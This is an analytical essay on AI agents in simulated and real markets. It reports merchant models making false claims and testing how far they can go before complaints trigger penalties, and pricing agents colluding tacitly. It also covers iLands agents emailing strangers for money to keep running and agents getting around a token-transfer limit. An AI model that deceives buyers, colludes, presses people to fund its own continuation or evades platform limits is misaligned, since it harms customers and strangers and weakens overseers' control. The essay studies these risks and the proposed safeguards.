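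A farmer usually notices losing money, but these models did not connect their falling sales with their false claims until something prompted them to look, even though they had the relevant information. Similarly, in *Sticky Collusion*, a penalty worked better with an explanation. Even if no one learns from it, a penalty can still improve a market by moving customers away from dishonest sellers.

A perfectly calculating liar could keep complaints just below the threshold. Yang and colleagues told the models to try this, but the models drew too many complaints and lost their reputations. However, these simulated merchants could not start again under new names. In Agent Bazaar's car market, sellers could do so, and such a penalty would only affect how soon a dishonest seller changed names.

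### Price wars and price coordination

Agents can also harm a market without deceiving anyone. Karten and colleagues ran a second experiment in which five firms sold identical goods for a simulated year. Each unit cost a firm $1, overhead was $2 a day, and about 30 customers came each day. Each customer looked at three of the firms and bought from the cheapest.

Assuming each customer buys one unit, a firm can raise its profit by undercutting the others. If all five firms charge $1.50, each serves six customers and makes $1 a day after overhead. A firm that cuts its price to $1.45 wins every customer who sees it, 18 on average, and makes $6.10. The other four are left with three customers each and lose 50 cents a day, so they have to cut their prices too. If a firm cuts its price to $1.10, 18 customers leave only $1.80 to cover overhead, which is not enough.

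The models had no instruction to start a price war, and their results differed widely.

| Model running all five firms | Bankruptcies among 15 firms in three runs | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash cut prices below cost until most went bankrupt, and the survivor then charged far more. In a real market, such high prices would attract new firms, but the simulation allowed none to enter. Under the published formula, each firm also loses 5 per cent of its cash to a tax every day. A firm that earned a steady $5 a day before this tax would approach a balance of only $100, which is little protection in a price war. The tax probably made bankruptcies more common.

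Firms did worse when customers could compare all five, because a price cut then reached every customer. When customers saw only one firm, undercutting won no extra sales that day. The researchers also told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. This worked well when customers saw one firm. When customers saw three, bankruptcies with Gemini 3 Flash became rare only once all five firms had the instruction. When customers saw all five, most firms still failed.

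#### Prompts that learned to keep prices up

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products over 30 periods. Each seller saw the other's prices but could not send messages. After each round of simulated markets, another language model studied the records and rewrote the strategic advice given to both sellers.

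Even before this process began, the sellers charged more than the competitive price, defined here as the one at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. After three rounds of rewriting, their prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned if a single company had owned both products. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers avoid competing without making an agreement. The advice was to keep a stable gap to the rival's price, avoid ties and raise prices when the rival did, and it included no instruction to fix prices. The sellers behaved the same way in markets that had not been used in the rewriting.

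The evidence for the improvement is modest. Total profit did not change significantly. The gap between the sellers' profit and the monopoly profit did change significantly (p = 0.03), but that result comes from four markets and is one of several possible comparisons between rounds. Although nobody asked for collusion, the set-up favoured it, because both sellers received the same advice and the model that wrote it aimed to raise their combined profit.

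The two experiments' results are compatible. Tian's experiment had two sellers with different products, so a small price cut won only some of the customers. In the other, five firms sold identical goods, so each had much more to gain from undercutting, and high prices were harder to sustain. The Ethereum bots that slowed their bidding also mostly faced a single rival. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided a price war in the same market where Gemini 3 Flash did not.

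This also complicates the remedy in Agent Bazaar. Firms that refuse to match a rival's price cuts can keep a market from collapsing, but they can also keep prices high. In the stable versions of the experiment, customers paid 1.45 to 2.69 times the unit cost. A designer has to decide how much competition is too much before training agents to restrain it.

### Agents that asked strangers for money

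In September 2026 several journalists reported emails from AI agents asking for money to keep running. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, wrote that it had been trying to earn its first $20 and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me". The agents came from iLands, a platform where AI agents and people can trade. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes their work as useless tasks followed by begging.

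PawLogic, the company behind iLands, explains the incentive in its launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026). Thinking, communicating and using tools all use up an agent's tokens, the platform's internal units for computing costs. An agent that runs out becomes dormant but keeps its history and possessions. The founder, Kaixin Tang, gave the numbers in a post that Smith (2026) reproduced. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, or 23 cents. A starting balance therefore lasts roughly two to six weeks, and $20 would pay for almost three months.

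"Shutdown" overstates what the agents faced, since Tang called dormancy a recoverable state. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were dormant, but that may be because many were new or because PawLogic was paying much of the cost itself, so the low number is not evidence that the agents were earning enough to cover their costs. Yun reported no orders in 26 days.

Some of the emails offered something for sale instead of begging. Jay's *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* quotes a message in which an iLands agent offered a competitor report for $20, said that an AI had sent the message, and promised not to write again. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) also attributes these offers to the agents' need to buy tokens.

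This case is hard to place among the three kinds. PawLogic says nobody scripted the social behaviour it saw in an earlier trial, such as agents pooling tokens to rescue one another, but that statement does not cover the emails. The company set the agents' cost of living and left them to find an income. Tang presents payment as a sign that somebody valued the work, so an agent that earns money through pity raises that proxy without doing anything useful. This would be unprompted gaming if the agents devised the appeals themselves and somebody paid, but the published accounts don't show that either happened.

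PawLogic also reports that when it limited how many tokens agents could transfer in a day, a mutual-aid group of agents began recording debts to settle later. If this is accurate, the agents found a way around the limit without being told to. But the claim comes from the company's own publicity, and the debts may not have defeated whatever purpose the limit had.

A different agent emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier, who describes the message in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). It said that it had a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn this into $10. Its rules barred it from forging documents or borrowing its operator's identity. A person had set the target and deadline, and the agent looked for strangers who might help.

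### Where agents resemble farmers

Self-dealing may be common on x402, but the ledger does not show that AI agents are responsible. Splitting one seller into many identities worked in Agent Bazaar, but the researchers had built the splitting into the experiment. None of these experiments let an agent decide whether to open a second account, so they cannot show how often agents would. But a profit-seeking agent has the same reason as a person to use new identities if they are free and start with a good reputation.

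The agents were often worse than farmers at responding to financial incentives. They sold below cost and ignored penalties that were ruining their sales. Designers can't count on this weakness lasting, because owners can drop agents that lose money and improve the instructions of the rest. Tian's experiment automates that kind of improvement.

Lower labour costs probably matter more than any new kind of cheating. Moving money between thousands of wallets was already cheap, as the fake airdrop on ZKsync Era showed. Language models reduce the cost of work that used to need a person, such as reading a programme's rules, writing software and giving each account a different writing style. Under the free-entry model, a $10,000 pool supports about one farmer if preparation costs $10,000, but about ten if it costs $100. Small programmes that were safe because nobody bothered to study them may no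 longer be safe.

When agents can write messages cheaply, they can also take up a lot of other people's time. Suppose an email costs an agent five cents and a sale brings in $20. Sending emails is profitable if more than one recipient in 400 buys. If the other 399 each spend half a minute on the message, they lose more than three hours in total for one sale. LayerZero's reviewers faced a similar imbalance during its bounty scheme. But reviewers can use AI too, so it is not obvious which side gains more.

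### Identity, deposits and reputation

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that very general AI capabilities could first emerge from many specialised agents working together, so safety research should cover the markets in which they interact. They propose many layers of protection for these markets. Three of them, verified ownership, deposits and reputation, address weaknesses that token projects exposed. The paper does not test any of them, so the token record is some of the best evidence available.

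#### Verified owners

To enter the market, each agent would need a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Agents created by other agents would also need an identifiable owner.

Linking agents to their owners addresses the main weakness of airdrops, whose rules could apply only to addresses. A market can then apply a cap or a reputation to all of an owner's agents together, so the owner gains nothing by splitting activity among them. The market should not limit each owner to one agent, because a company may have good reasons to run a thousand.

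A dishonest operator could still pay other people to register as owners, much as Axie owners recruited scholars. Legal responsibility makes this harder, because the registered owner of a fraudulent agent might have to answer for the fraud, while someone who rents out a proof of personhood for an airdrop risks little. How much this deters people depends on whether anyone enforces that responsibility across borders.

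The harder problem may be getting agents to use a market that checks identities. Hodge notes that registers of agents already exist, but that registration is voluntary, nobody verifies claims of ownership, and most participants do not use them. If an open payment system remains available alongside such a market, the agents with the most to hide will prefer the open system.

#### Deposits

An agent would have to put up a deposit before taking on a task with serious consequences, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. The deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable is calculated in the same way as for airdrops. It would have to be about 4.7 times the gain from cheating if the overseer caught 17.5 per cent of cheats, and equal to the gain if it caught half.

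Reserving deposits for serious tasks is sensible, since nobody would lock up money to buy a one-cent piece of data. But Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that an overseer may struggle when each agent contributes a small, apparently normal part of the harm. Deposits would also do little about price wars, because a firm that sells below cost mainly hurts itself and its rivals, which would be hard to call malicious.

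#### Reputation

Tomašev and colleagues say that a reputation system must resist Sybil accounts and manipulation. This is more a requirement than a method, and the token cases show how difficult it is to meet. If reputation comes from completed sales, a seller can raise its own by buying from itself, which costs nothing on x402. If it comes from badges or reviews, software can collect the badges or write the reviews. Reputation also deters cheating only if starting again under a new name is worse for the seller than repairing the old one, and in Agent Bazaar it was not.

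Verifying who owns each agent would help with all of this, because a market could ignore sales between agents with the same owner and carry a bad record over to the owner's next agent. Sellers can fake sales to improve their records more easily than they can manipulate complaints from real buyers, and Yang and colleagues show that complaints can protect customers even when nobody checks whether they are true. They do not test what happens when rivals submit false complaints, which agents could easily write. LayerZero's experience suggests that people would submit false complaints if filing them were free.

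#### Taxes and secrecy

The paper also suggests a very small tax on transactions between agents to discourage spam. The bots' share of activity on Base fell after it introduced a minimum gas price, which is encouraging. But honest payments on x402 are tiny too. A tax of a tenth of a cent would have cost the busiest wallet on Base about $13,000 for its 13.2 million payments, but it would also have added about a sixth to the network's typical payment of 0.6 cents. A tax high enough to stop the spam might also stop the trade in cheap data. The tax suits email better, because a cent is a small charge for a message worth sending, while someone who sends a million messages would owe $10,000.

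Another proposal is to hide the details of monitoring from the agents, as Artemis does with its filter. This would make wrong accusations hard to contest, as secret airdrop tests do, so the market would need people or institutions that can see the evidence and reverse a decision.
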